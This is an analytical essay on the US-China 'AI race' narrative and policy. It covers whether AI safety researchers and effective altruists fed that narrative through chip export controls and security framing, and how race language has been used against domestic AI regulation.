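Politicians of both parties say much the same. Within days of DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told his colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*). At the hearing that Ted Cruz announced in May 2025, his Democratic counterpart Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Biden had insisted in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead, though he also asked for safeguards. Vice President JD Vance worried that if America paused AI development for safety, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", as quoted in Lawfare.

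Rendall and colleagues suspect that some of these people believe what they say and that others are inflating the threat. They compare the technology industry with earlier lobbies that knew more than the public, stood to gain from rivalry, and exaggerated foreign dangers. The comparison is plausible but doesn't fit OpenAI very well. Altman and his co-founders set up OpenAI as a nonprofit partly because they feared what AI might do, and Open Philanthropy later gave it $30 million. Altman was therefore both a technology executive seeking money and a fairly prominent member of the AI safety world when he told intelligence officials about a Chinese AGI project in 2017.

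### Safety researchers and the chip controls

In Zuckerberg's race, an American company that fell behind would lose customers to a Chinese one but might win them back later, whereas the first to reach AGI might stay ahead for good. Transformer lists three ideas that became popular with American policymakers after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022: that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that it would give its first owner a "decisive strategic advantage".

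People who worried about AI had worked these ideas out years earlier. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote about decisive strategic advantage long before ChatGPT. As the analyst Paul Triolo points out in The Cairo Review, Bostrom was interested in whether developers should share their work openly and hardly discussed great-power rivalry. But anyone who accepts all three ideas and also believes that China is close behind has a strong reason to hurry. Many of the most important people in AI policy hold this view and also want to believe in the danger of losing control, a combination that the Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) calls weird.

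These ideas reached the government partly through a few institutions. One was the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired. The commission reported in 2021 that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans." It wanted the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and the government to tighten export controls on chipmaking equipment.

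The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, received much of its money from Open Philanthropy. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute and also served on Schmidt's commission. According to Transformer, WIRED traced the main work on the October 2022 export controls to several people, including Matheny, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra, whose careers had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. Buchanan and Chhabra both took technology posts in the White House, and Chhabra later testified to the Senate about chips on behalf of Anthropic.

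Open Philanthropy also funded RAND, the research institute Matheny later led, and the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy's founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic's staff in 2025. None of this was secret or improper. Foundations and think tanks try to influence policy, and these were unusually good at it.

Triolo is harsher, arguing that safety researchers developed a way to control AI that American officials then turned into a way to contain China. The researchers' method was *compute governance*, which means controlling AI development by controlling the hardware it needs. Chips are convenient to control because only a few companies can make the best ones, and AI companies can't copy them the way they copy programs. In 2018 Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and Jack Clark (later a co-founder of Anthropic)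 drew attention to computing power in a well-known report on malicious uses of AI. In Triolo's account, chips became a way to hold China back once the worry about misuse had narrowed to China. He says former CSET staff in the White House and the Commerce Department then drove the work on controls and heavily influenced Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser.

He also accuses Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of changing sides. In 2017 Amodei warned that a US-China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". By 2024 he wanted to restrict China's access to chips and the tools for making them, so that democracies would get powerful AI before autocracies.

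Triolo establishes that the people and ideas were present, but he has more trouble showing that Washington needed them to adopt the controls. By his own account, the controls also came from the idea of "choke point technologies", which Sullivan, congressional critics of China and various think tanks took up. That idea does not require any opinion about AGI, and Washington had begun restricting technology sales to particular Chinese firms before anyone applied it to the whole trade in AI chips. The government justified the controls mainly on military grounds, such as the danger that China would use supercomputers to model weapons. Triolo thinks this justification is confused, but if officials believed it, they had a sufficient reason to act that was independent of alignment research.

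The dates also weaken his case. The controls came out a month before ChatGPT, and according to Transformer, senior officials became increasingly worried about AGI only after ChatGPT. Fear of AGI therefore explains the later tightening of the controls better than their introduction. In January 2025, Axios reporters looked back on their background conversations with Biden's top officials and wrote that every move was meant "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch." That is good evidence of what the officials thought by the end of Biden's term, but it doesn't show who persuaded them or whether they needed persuading.

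Safety advocates bear much more responsibility for the race narrative if Schmidt counts as one of them than if he is an industry man with security interests. Effective altruism, a movement that studies how people can do the most good with their time and money, provided much of the early funding and staff for AI safety, and in 2023 some of its members argued online about whether Schmidt was one of their own. He had warned publicly that AI could threaten human existence, and people from his philanthropy had attended the movement's conferences looking for projects to fund. Doubters replied that he saw AI much as a general sees a nuclear bomb, as something dangerous that America should have before its enemies. In 2025 he wrote the paper on deterring superintelligence projects with Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and with Wang, who had just taken out his "AI War" advertisement.

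### The commission's Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published its annual report. Its top recommendation was that Congress set up and pay for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commissioners wanted government and industry to work together on the program but did not explain how the money should be spent. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" and that it was critical to take the Chinese extremely seriously.

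The journalist Garrison Lovely went through the report the day it appeared and wrote *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* for Obsolete. He found that the commissioners mentioned AGI only a handful of times in 793 pages and 344 endnotes, always when recommending that the United States race to build it, and that they offered no evidence that China was doing so. Lovely added that China might still be racing, but he asked Helberg why a commission with solid evidence would have left it out. Helberg had not replied when the article appeared.

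Lovely also found signs that the commissioners didn't know the subject well. They referred several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and described OpenAI as a model. Their inconsistent definition of AGI was a worse mistake, because it is in the recommendation itself. They defined AGI as a system as good as or better than people at all cognitive tasks, and then as one that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task." These are very different goals, so a government that funded the program wouldn't know when it had finished.

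Some of Lovely's readers thought the mistakes didn't matter, since an official can get a chatbot's name wrong and still be right that AGI would change the world. They also objected that he had relied on China's public 2017 plan, which is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024. Lovely replied that he had also cited later sources, and that when a commission like this one fails to find evidence of a Chinese race to AGI, that is fairly convincing evidence against one.

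That reply seems to me too generous to the commission.

Lovely himself found remarkably little analysis of China's intentions in the report. A lack of evidence is informative only if someone has looked for it, so readers can learn more from its absence here about how the commissioners reached their recommendation than about Beijing.

Lovely compared the episode with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when defense officials and hawkish politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The claim helped John F. Kennedy become president and justified a large military buildup. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens.

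He later added a comment by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI. Gwern passed on the impressions of Steve Hsu, a longtime China hawk who had been talking to investors, officials and researchers in China and came away thinking that nobody there was interested in an AI arms race. This is one person's impression, reported secondhand, but Hsu had predicted for years that China would overtake the West, so he wasn't inclined to play down its ambitions. Gwern also asked what the United States would do if it got AGI a year before China. That would show China that AGI was possible and give it a strong reason to build its own, and Gwern doubted that the advocates of racing had any plan for that year.

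The commission can only advise, but its proposal made a dominance claim respectable. The clearest connection behind the proposal is to the defense contractor Palantir. Transformer describes Helberg, who has since become an under secretary of state, as an adviser to Palantir's Karp. No document shows that a safety organization asked for the program, but the commissioners had got the idea somewhere that AGI was within reach and worth a wartime effort.

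### The argument among effective altruists

The commission's proposal dismayed many effective altruists, and some blamed themselves. In online discussions they pointed to "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay, which many influential people had read and Ivanka Trump had shared on social media. Aschenbrenner had come up through the movement, and prominent members had mentored him. Others answered that nobody had made him write a chapter about beating China, and that his mentors surely never wanted an arms race. One compared the movement with the physicists of the 1930s, saying that there would have been no atomic bomb without them, but that it wasn't clear better norms among physicists would have prevented it.

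The critics also objected to the movement's central message, which for years had been that superintelligence might arrive soon and would be immensely powerful as well as dangerous. They said some listeners were bound to ignore the danger and try to build it first. On this view, even a warning that never mentions China can feed a race, which fits RAND's result that countries have less reason to hold back when they expect AGI soon.

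The movement's defenders asked what it should have done instead. If its members believed that AGI was coming, they could hardly say otherwise, and many had kept quiet or advised others to. The defenders doubted that silence had helped much, since the power of AI would become obvious as it arrived. That is probably right about 2026, but less obviously so about 2021 or 2022, when the timing of a warning could still affect who acted on it and how.

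Export controls divided people more sharply than Aschenbrenner did. Critics saw the controls as a declaration of hostility that would push the two economies apart and leave each country with less to lose from a race. One said it was hard to think of a worse policy for anyone who wanted to prevent an arms race. Another thought at the time that work on the controls was harmful, and became more pessimistic about the movement's AI policy efforts after seeing colleagues celebrate the controls as a great success.

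People who remembered CSET's early years disputed this account. They said the think tank was known for opposing escalation and did substantial research to show that Chinese AI was less advanced than many people in Washington believed. Effective altruists supported that research because they thought false alarms about China made an arms race more likely. Even some of the critics acknowledged that Helen Toner, a founding member of CSET's staff, had written a good deal against hawkish views.

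If those recollections are accurate, CSET's work pushed both against a race and toward one. According to the race models, research showing that China is further behind than Americans think should make a cautious leader more careful. But the controls that former CSET staff helped to design may have increased China's fear of losing. Supporters of the controls pointed out that they held China back without speeding up American work, so they weren't the same as racing. That difference is real, but Chinese officials may not see it that way after their country has lost access to the best chips. Some people in the movement also took a harder line. One participant in an AI security meeting in Las Vegas reported hearing very hawkish opinions from people worried about existential risk.

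All these accounts come from people recalling their own and their friends' intentions, often while upset, so they are better evidence of what the movement was arguing about than of what it caused.

A smaller dispute in 2023 shows how people can repeat the race narrative without meaning to promote it. The Center for AI Safety is a nonprofit best known for a statement, signed by many leading researchers, that compares the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In an August newsletter, the center wrote that the United States and China had been competing for chips for years, and that China had tried to keep its supply by smuggling, buying chips just under the legal performance limit, and investing in its own chip industry.

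Oliver Sourbut, a safety researcher who otherwise admired the newsletter, wrote to the Center to complain about its use of the word "China". Companies had bought the chips, smugglers had moved them, and he saw no sign that one actor had coordinated this. The competition was also not simply between the two countries. Google has much more reason to worry about Microsoft's supply of chips than about Alibaba's, and Nvidia, an American company, had designed chips to fit just within the rules so that it could keep selling to Chinese customers. Sourbut suggested that "people and organizations in China" would be more accurate. He feared that the shorthand would encourage an us-against-them mentality and make cooperation look impossible.

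Sourbut overstated the case in one respect, because the Chinese government does invest in chipmaking, and it is fair to describe that as something "China" does. But his objection holds for the smuggling. Readers who think the government is smuggling chips will draw different conclusions about its intentions than readers who think traders are doing it for money. Sourbut published his letter and invited the Center to respond, but he printed no reply. He later conceded that his tone had been unkind and that the newsletter was better than most writing on the subject. The Center had probably picked up a way of speaking that was already common in Washington, and a newsletter for people interested in AI safety can't have done much to spread it further.

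### Would Washington have raced anyway?

Zuckerberg cited competition with China as an argument against regulation in 2018. Anthropic wasn't founded until 2021, so he can't have got the argument from there. Matheny's career shows one way the idea might have traveled from safety researchers to government. He studied existential risk at Oxford, served on Schmidt's commission, ran CSET and then worked in the White House. His career is also evidence that safety researchers had some part in the chip controls.

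Documents can't show what the White House would have done with somebody else in the job. The national security commission's report recommended tighter chip controls in 2021, but it isn't independent evidence that controls were coming regardless of CSET, because Matheny was also a member of that commission. Many people in Washington had a motive to talk about China, so finding a second person with the same idea doesn't prove that the second would have acted without the first. Drafts, internal memos and frank interviews with the officials would help more than additional public statements.

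The change of administration in 2025 comes closer to testing whether race talk depended on the AI safety movement. Several of Trump's advisers rejected the beliefs about AGI that safety researchers had helped to spread. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", Transformer reports. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's." Their connections were with investors and companies such as Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and Palantir rather than with Open Philanthropy. Race talk continued anyway. The new administration opened its AI Action Plan with a race for global dominance, and in September 2026 Trump was still declaring that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

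The race narrative can evidently survive without AGI and without safety advocates in the government. The test is imperfect because Trump's team inherited a debate in which their predecessors had already talked a great deal about China. They may also have found the language useful because both parties were used to it. But companies had been supplying that language since 2017, and a politician who wanted to beat China could find many people willing to help him make the case.

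Safety-linked officials and Anthropic sought tighter chip controls, which Nvidia and much of the technology industry opposed. Sacks thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. Opposition from such powerful companies makes it easier to believe that the safety advocates' efforts changed the outcome. If safety advocates made the rivalry with China worse, they probably did so more by helping to design the controls than by talking about a race.

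## What studies of official texts say about race language and domestic safety rules

In September 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper against several antitrust bills in the House of Representatives. The bills would have limited mergers by the largest technology companies and made them share data with competitors. The lobby group said the bills would threaten national security, partly because foreign companies wouldn't have to follow the same rules. Twelve former senior defense officials then signed a similarly worded letter. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or linked to big technology companies.

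The episode appears in the AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023). AI Now studies the power of technology companies, and people connected with it have written much of the research on what race talk does to American regulation. This research, by them and others, consists mostly of close readings of hearings, lobbying papers and news reports. It bears on the second link in the critics' case, that belief in a race moves policy away from safeguards.

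### One argument against many rules

AI Now found that companies cited China in debates over antitrust, privacy and public spending. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing in 2018 included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies." A vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce later said that a federal privacy law could hurt American companies in their race with China. Both arguments suggest that Chinese technology companies face little regulation, which was out of date by the early 2020s, when Beijing had used its antitrust law against Alibaba and Tencent and was adding rules on data protection.

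Appeals to the AI race helped win public money. Officials planned a shared pool of computing power so that researchers around the country could work on AI without depending on a few large firms. The AI Now Institute objected that the government would have to rent the computers from those same firms. In a 2025 follow-up, it added that a Biden national security memo had since turned the plan into a project for national competitiveness.

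Officials don't always reach the same conclusion as the companies, though. In July 2021 Biden signed an order on competition that said the answer to foreign monopolies was "not the tolerance of domestic monopolization." He was worried about the same foreign rivals as the lobbyists, but he saw them as a reason to regulate.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for shared beliefs in six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She sorted passages from about 15 hours of testimony into themes. Industry witnesses and senators agreed that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies were building it in line with American values. Leach calls the last belief AI nationalism. Rijul Gupta, who runs the AI company Deep Media, warned senators not to copy China's state-driven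 approach to regulation, and William Dally of Nvidia spoke of "preserving the U.S. lead."

Leach gives examples but no counts, so we can't tell how often anyone in the hearings used China as a reason to reject a rule. Some of her quotations don't show this. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said a pause in AI development wasn't going to happen and compared the industry to a gold rush, but he didn't mention China in the passage Leach quotes. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party, but someone can believe that and still want to regulate OpenAI.

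By 2025 the companies were more direct. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, draws on their submissions to the White House for its AI Action Plan, along with speeches, executive orders and hearings. OpenAI warned that state AI laws could weaken national security. Google wanted the federal government to override state laws on the most advanced models, and said this would allow a single national framework focused on security. Abiri chose the texts to illustrate an argument, which they do well, but they can't show what share of lobbying used China as a reason, or what Congress would have done if it hadn't.

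### When a rule becomes a question of survival

Suppose a legislator is considering a rule that would make AI companies test whether their models could help someone make bioweapons. She would normally ask what the tests cost and how much danger they remove. Abiri argues that race language turns her decision into a yes-or-no question about national survival, and that leniency becomes the only patriotic answer. He calls the resulting doctrine the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its adherents believe that each extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk a rule could bring.

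Arbel and Tokson make a similar complaint. They point out that every advanced economy weighs technological leadership against the harm an industry does, whether it makes prescription drugs or burns coal. Race talk exempts AI from this treatment and gives companies that neglect safety a "convenient alibi". Even people who favor rules can accept the exemption. When Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Senate in May 2025 for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", he was proposing a test that ignores a rule's benefits.

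Arbel and Tokson mainly object that the AI race has no finish line. The space race had one, the first moon landing, but countries will keep developing AI after any breakthrough. A leader could make its victory permanent only by conquering or disabling its rival, which people who talk of winning rarely propose. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* also criticizes the idea of a contest with a single finish line and a single victor.

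Going faster may not widen the leader's lead. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed other companies that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Companies also copy one another by training models on a rival's output. Anthropic says three Chinese firms used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

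Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads last. Nobody has caught up with the best chip-printing machines in decades, because building them takes enormous investment and know-how that engineers can't get from a published paper. This exception supports the case for export controls, which keep those machines, among other things, from China. Arbel and Tokson also concede that AI which rapidly improved itself could produce a lasting lead, though they expect diminishing returns. Anyone who doesn't expect diminishing returns can argue that the race has a finish line, or something close to one.

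Abiri concludes that deregulation gains too little time to justify the danger. On a popular website where users compare chatbots, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, despite America's large advantage in computing power. The comparison measures which answers users prefer, so it may miss differences on harder work. Still, the narrowing gap casts doubt on the expectation that an American lead would provide years for safety research.

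He is less convincing when he argues that rules hardly slow companies down. One of his examples is the US Food and Drug Administration, which cut its median review time for new drugs from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed and funded the process. This shows that a well-run regulator is faster than a badly run one, but not that drug companies would be slower with no regulator.

Abiri also argues that deregulation makes a country less safe even if it produces a lead. In the near term, governments need labeling and disclosure rules to deal with cheap fake videos and automated propaganda. Within a few years, they will need companies to screen DNA orders and test models that could help someone make a pathogen. If AI eventually becomes powerful enough to resist correction, developers will have to find the problem before they release the system. A country that drops these safeguards to go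 faster makes itself easier to attack, and its rivals will soon have the same models anyway.

### Safety thresholds from the nuclear age

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), both of AI Now, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that talk of an AI race has also changed what people mean by safety. They compare AI with nuclear power, for which the engineer Chauncey Starr helped develop formal risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life, and a design target at least a thousand times lower. He thought engineers in a democracy should estimate the risks and let the public and its representatives decide which to accept.

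Engineers still use numbers of this kind. Under one common standard, a protective system such as an emergency shutoff gets a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. A level 1 system may fail up to one time in ten when needed, and a level 4 system no more than one time in 10,000. The engineers then write a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that this particular system is safe enough for its specific use.

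Khlaaf and Myers West looked for the equivalent in AI companies' safety frameworks, op-eds by executives and safety advocates, and the work of a Pentagon task force on generative AI. They don't explain how they chose these texts. They found that the texts use the engineers' terms but don't give numbers. Google DeepMind's framework uses a safety case to help set a target, but a safety case is supposed to show that a system meets an existing target. Other documents include promises that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining one or specifying how unlikely it has to be. The Pentagon task force evaluated models' general capabilities, whereas aviation regulators certify a specific aircraft design against specific requirements.

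Khlaaf and Myers West say these loose standards matter because companies invoke the race with China to get their models into military systems quickly. They blame "AI safety" organizations as well as companies, since both treat safety as a matter of alignment and hypothetical abilities, when it used to mean that a machine works reliably and doesn't kill people. They think this made it easier for Vice President Vance to dismiss "hand-wringing about safety" in a speech that also called for reliable power plants, which are reliable because generations of engineers worried about safety.

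The comparison works well for a targeting system or a chatbot in a military headquarters, where someone can specify the task and count the errors. It works less well for loss of control. Engineers know how often valves fail because they have observed many of them, but no such record exists for superintelligence, so a company that claimed a one in 10,000 chance of disaster would mostly be guessing. Khlaaf and Myers West called dangerous abilities speculative in April 2025, a year before Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities.

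They don't show that safety organizations caused any military system to pass a test it should have failed. Their worst cases of undertested AI are Israeli targeting systems in Gaza, and they offer no evidence that any safety framework contributed to those.

Starr's career even suggests that a race and strict safety rules can coexist. He helped develop the Hiroshima bomb, thought Truman was right to use it, and worked out his limits while the United States was in an arms race with the Soviet Union. But his limits applied to power plants, not to the weapons program. Abiri cites a 2017 Harvard report which found that the program's leaders went ahead with tests without imagining the danger of fallout from thermonuclear bombs. They were more worried that deterrence would fail. If AI follows the same pattern, hospitals may get careful rules while the armed forces, where officials feel the competition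 most, get much weaker ones.

### Hostility toward Chinese people

McInerney's *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024) is about a harm that doesn't depend on safety rules. In 2022 and 2023 McInerney set up daily Google alerts for eight phrases, including "AI arms race" and "China US tech competition". She picked out relevant articles, mostly from American media, and examined their language. She was collecting them for AI Now's timeline of race rhetoric, so her study and the institute's account share much of their evidence. Because she searched for talk of an arms race, her results can show what that talk is like but not how common it is.

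McInerney found that articles often described the race as a clash between civilizations. Governments can bargain over chips, but it is hard to see what they could offer each other in a dispute about who their people are. She also found old stereotypes of Asians as devious and robotic, which Americans had applied to Japan in the 1980s when they feared its car industry. In 1982, during that panic, Vincent Chin, a Chinese American, was murdered. She compares his case with the China Initiative, a Justice Department program that looked for Chinese spies in American research institutions from 2018 to 2022 and led to racial profiling.

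The language was no calmer after DeepSeek's success in January 2025. *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* (Povolny, 2025) quotes a Palantir executive telling Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China."

Safety advocates have a practical reason, as well as a moral one, to care about suspicion of Chinese researchers. The more Americans see any Chinese researcher as an agent of Beijing, the harder it is for the two countries' experts to discuss loss of control in public. Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* reports that allies of the technology industry criticized Senator Bernie Sanders for inviting two Chinese scholars to a panel he held on AI's existential threat.

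### Do the findings apply to safety advocates?

Most of the speakers in these studies, like Zuckerberg, already wanted less regulation before they mentioned China. So the studies show that people can cite the race with China to argue against a rule, and that companies often do. They don't show that people who cite the race to argue for a rule will fail to get it, because nobody compared the two groups.

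Leach could have made such a comparison, because the witnesses she studied included Dario Amodei, Helen Toner and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both of whom had signed a call for a six-month pause. But she was studying the industry's influence, and her table of witnesses lists Bengio partly under industry. She quotes Russell's testimony that AGI might be worth $14 quadrillion.

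She did find that senators tended to drop the qualifications from witnesses' testimony, which should worry advocates. Altman said that AI might one day help to cure cancer but couldn't do so yet. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses." Senators may likewise remember a warning that China is close behind and forget the testing requirement that came with it. This is an analogy, but it is probably the best reason in these studies to think the findings carry over.

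Abiri counts Amodei among the people who frame AI as a race. Amodei told senators in 2023 that AI posed grave threats to national security within two or three years, and that a pause would hand power to adversaries. In its advice on the AI Action Plan, Anthropic asked the government to build the capacity to assess any powerful model quickly. It also asked officials to remove "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment". Abiri thinks framing AI as a race encourages acceleration. The request to remove barriers plainly does, but he has no evidence that any senator who heard Amodei's warnings became less willing to regulate.

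In November 2024 a coalition wrote to congressional leaders in support of a bill to speed up permits for energy and mining projects, saying that "America's leadership in global innovation depends on" such reforms. The AI Now Institute attributes the letter to fossil fuel companies and tech lobbyists, but its footnote lists Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, first among the signers. The coalition didn't ask for weaker safety rules. Still, the letter shows how a safety group that adopts the language of American leadership can end up lobbying for more power plants, and therefore faster AI.

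AI Now's main complaint about the safety movement is that concern about existential risk brought the government closer to the industry, because most of the resulting measures were voluntary and companies such as Scale AI and Anthropic helped develop the tests. This complaint has little to do with China, since the same thing could have happened without any talk of a race.

The critics use the language themselves. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that weak safety standards may put the United States at a disadvantage against China. Abiri defends regulation on grounds of national security and borrows his near-, medium- and long-term threats from Amodei's testimony. Arbel and Tokson finish by proposing a different kind of "American AI leadership", in which American AI is the safest and most reliable. The critics could fairly reply that they are answering the advocates of racing on their own terms, but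 many safety advocates say the same. *Regulate or Compete?*, a blog post on US policy, goes further and argues that America's lead over China is large enough to justify guardrails even if they stifle innovation.

### Security rules that bind developers

Defenders of security language can also reply that governments will impose rules for security that they would never impose to protect consumers. Export controls are a clear American example. In 2025 Nvidia had to obey new restrictions that it expected to cost it $8 billion in sales in a single quarter. But those rules limit where a company can sell its chips and don't require anyone to build AI more carefully.

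China has a rule that comes closer. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public. Baidu, one of the country's leading AI companies, waited about six months to release its ERNIE Bot, according to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Abiri cites. Regulators delayed it even though Chinese leaders were calling AI a strategic technology at the time. Abiri mentions the delay to show that China regulates AI, but it also undercuts his claim that rules slow development only a little, since six months is longer than DeepSeek needed to catch up with o1. Later approvals took only weeks once companies knew what paperwork to submit.

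The Chinese rules are a flawed model for American safety advocates. The assessment is partly political censorship, because chatbots must respect "core socialist values". The government also softened the rules before they took effect, apparently as a compromise between security and helping its companies keep up. It dropped a requirement that every service get a license in advance.

The United States also briefly had a binding rule. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI made developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president power over industry for national defense. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A week later, David Sacks defended the decision by saying that Biden had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same," but Chinese companies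 had by then been submitting their chatbots for security assessments for almost a year and a half.

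## Why some advocates think security language is the only workable route

Anyone who proposes federal AI rules has to expect Sacks's question about whether China would do the same. Some safety advocates dispute that there is a race. Others accept that premise and answer the question, and many of them think they have no real alternative.

The case for using security language combines four claims: people in power act only on security and competition; advocates can describe safeguards in those terms without changing what the safeguards do; Washington already believes it is in a race, so one more advocate saying so adds little to the race; and an American lead allows time to be careful. The claims are independent, so someone who thinks a lead is useless for safety might still bring up China because they believe officials would otherwise stop listening.

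### What moved Republican lawmakers

*Making a conservative case for alignment* (2024) is the most detailed account of this kind of lobbying. AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, published it just after Trump won the presidential election. Its staff had spent months preparing for that result by meeting Republicans, including people from the House task force on AI, senior congressional aides and think tank researchers.

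The lobbyists began with technical basics, such as how little developers know about what happens inside their models. They report that this consistently led to "oh shit, this seems like a big deal" moments. Examples of poor security at AI companies and Chinese theft of American technology then made the problem feel urgent. The lobbyists held back their own proposals until listeners had absorbed all this. By then, they say, listeners were suggesting solutions themselves, such as more money for the government's AI Safety Institute and Pentagon work on preparing for AGI.

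When lawmakers asked how to solve alignment, AE Studio proposed a public-private research effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The lawmakers were receptive, especially when the company described it as a way to sustain American technological supremacy. In the same month, the US-China commission recommended a Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. A busy lawmaker could easily confuse the two proposals or support both, although the first would fund work to make AI controllable and the second would fund work to make it powerful.

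AE Studio doesn't name the lawmakers, count the meetings or describe any that went badly, and politicians are often polite to visitors who bring them an interesting problem. It admits in a footnote that it at first hesitated to recommend unconventional alignment research in Washington because it does that work itself. It doesn't report trying the pitch without mentioning China, and the technical explanation came first and apparently impressed people, so the meetings don't show that mentioning China was necessary.

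Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, makes a different appeal to conservatives in Townhall's *Why Conservatives Must Lead on Securing AI*. He writes mostly about Silicon Valley's left-wing leanings, online censorship and the danger that technology companies and the government will work together to spy on Americans. He lists China as one threat among several, alongside rogue regimes and terrorists who might build a bioweapon, and never says that America has to win a race. This is only one op-ed, and we can't tell from it whether the appeal persuaded anyone, but Steinhauser evidently thinks conservatives have reasons to worry about AI besides competition with China.

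A lobbyist for safety legislation, writing online in 2025, suggested another explanation for Republican reluctance. He said the staffers he met were waiting to learn the Trump administration's position and were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks. If he is right, they needed to hear from the White House more than they needed an argument about China.

Security arguments that don't mention a rival also get attention. After Anthropic announced Mythos, 32 House members from both parties asked the White House to deal with the many software flaws that such models can find. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported their letter and mentions no argument about China in it. The same newsletter describes an Illinois bill, supported by both OpenAI and Anthropic, that would require safety reports much as laws in California and New York do. Defenders of security language can reply that reporting requirements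 are mild, and that only Washington can limit the pace of AI development nationally or negotiate with Beijing. That is a good reason to care what Washington will listen to, but the claim that it listens only to security and competition still looks too strong, and the evidence for competition is weaker than the evidence for security.

### Whether the safeguards stay the same

Some safeguards, such as testing whether an AI model can help someone build bioweapons, are already security measures, so advocates don't need to reframe them. Measures that delay American companies are much harder to present as a way to compete with China.

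AE Studio dealt with this problem by leaving such measures out. It told Republicans that a conservative approach to alignment did not require slowing progress or giving up open-source models, and it preferred "lightweight governance focused on accelerating progress". It hoped for a *negative alignment tax*. An alignment tax is the added cost or lost performance from making a model safe, and it is negative if the safety work makes the model more useful. AE Studio expected the new government to reject any significant positive tax.

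This agenda could do a lot of good if alignment improves AI models, but if alignment requires months of delay, its supporters will have wrongly told lawmakers that delay was unnecessary. The company also promised "lasting technological dominance" to whichever country solved alignment first, which makes its pitch more about dominance than safety.

Anton Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, doubts that describing AI safety policies differently helps if the policies stay the same. In 2023, he writes, politicians knew that they didn't understand AI and welcomed experts' explanations. Advocates could emphasize national security to conservatives and the power of technology companies to liberals. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met several advocates and later founded an AI safety institute and hosted an international summit. By early 2025, when Leicht was writing, politicians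 thought they understood AI, and many Republicans associated safety rules with Biden. Leicht imagines the former head of "AI safety" returning to Congress as head of "AI security". The advocate couldn't say that he changed the name because "security sounds great to Republicans", so he would struggle to explain the difference when his demands were the same.

According to Leicht, advocates had already added secure data centers and hawkish export controls to their platform but had not lost their political baggage. He thinks they would have to give up some of their demands, and he asks whether that would include their worries about securitisation and race dynamics.

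This is a problem for the defenders of security language. AE Studio got a friendly hearing, but its agenda left out the burdensome measures. Leicht thinks no framing would win a friendly hearing for an agenda that includes them.

Events have since helped the defenders more than any framing did. Writing a year before Mythos, Leicht allowed that a serious incident could change the politics but warned against counting on one. By November 2026 the White House had issued an accord on superintelligence that, as Amodei describes it, recommends steps similar to his own proposal to place independent evaluators inside AI companies. The politics most likely changed because AI became more alarming.

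Advocates can't control which part of their message officials remember, even if they keep every safeguard in it. A commenter on *davekasten's shortform*, an online discussion thread, thought that warning governments about AGI would probably slow it down, but feared that they might instead conclude "build it first, don't worry we'll be super careful when we get close".

### What one more voice adds

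Talk of an AI race has flourished both with and without safety advocates in the government, so one more advocate who mentions China adds little to it.

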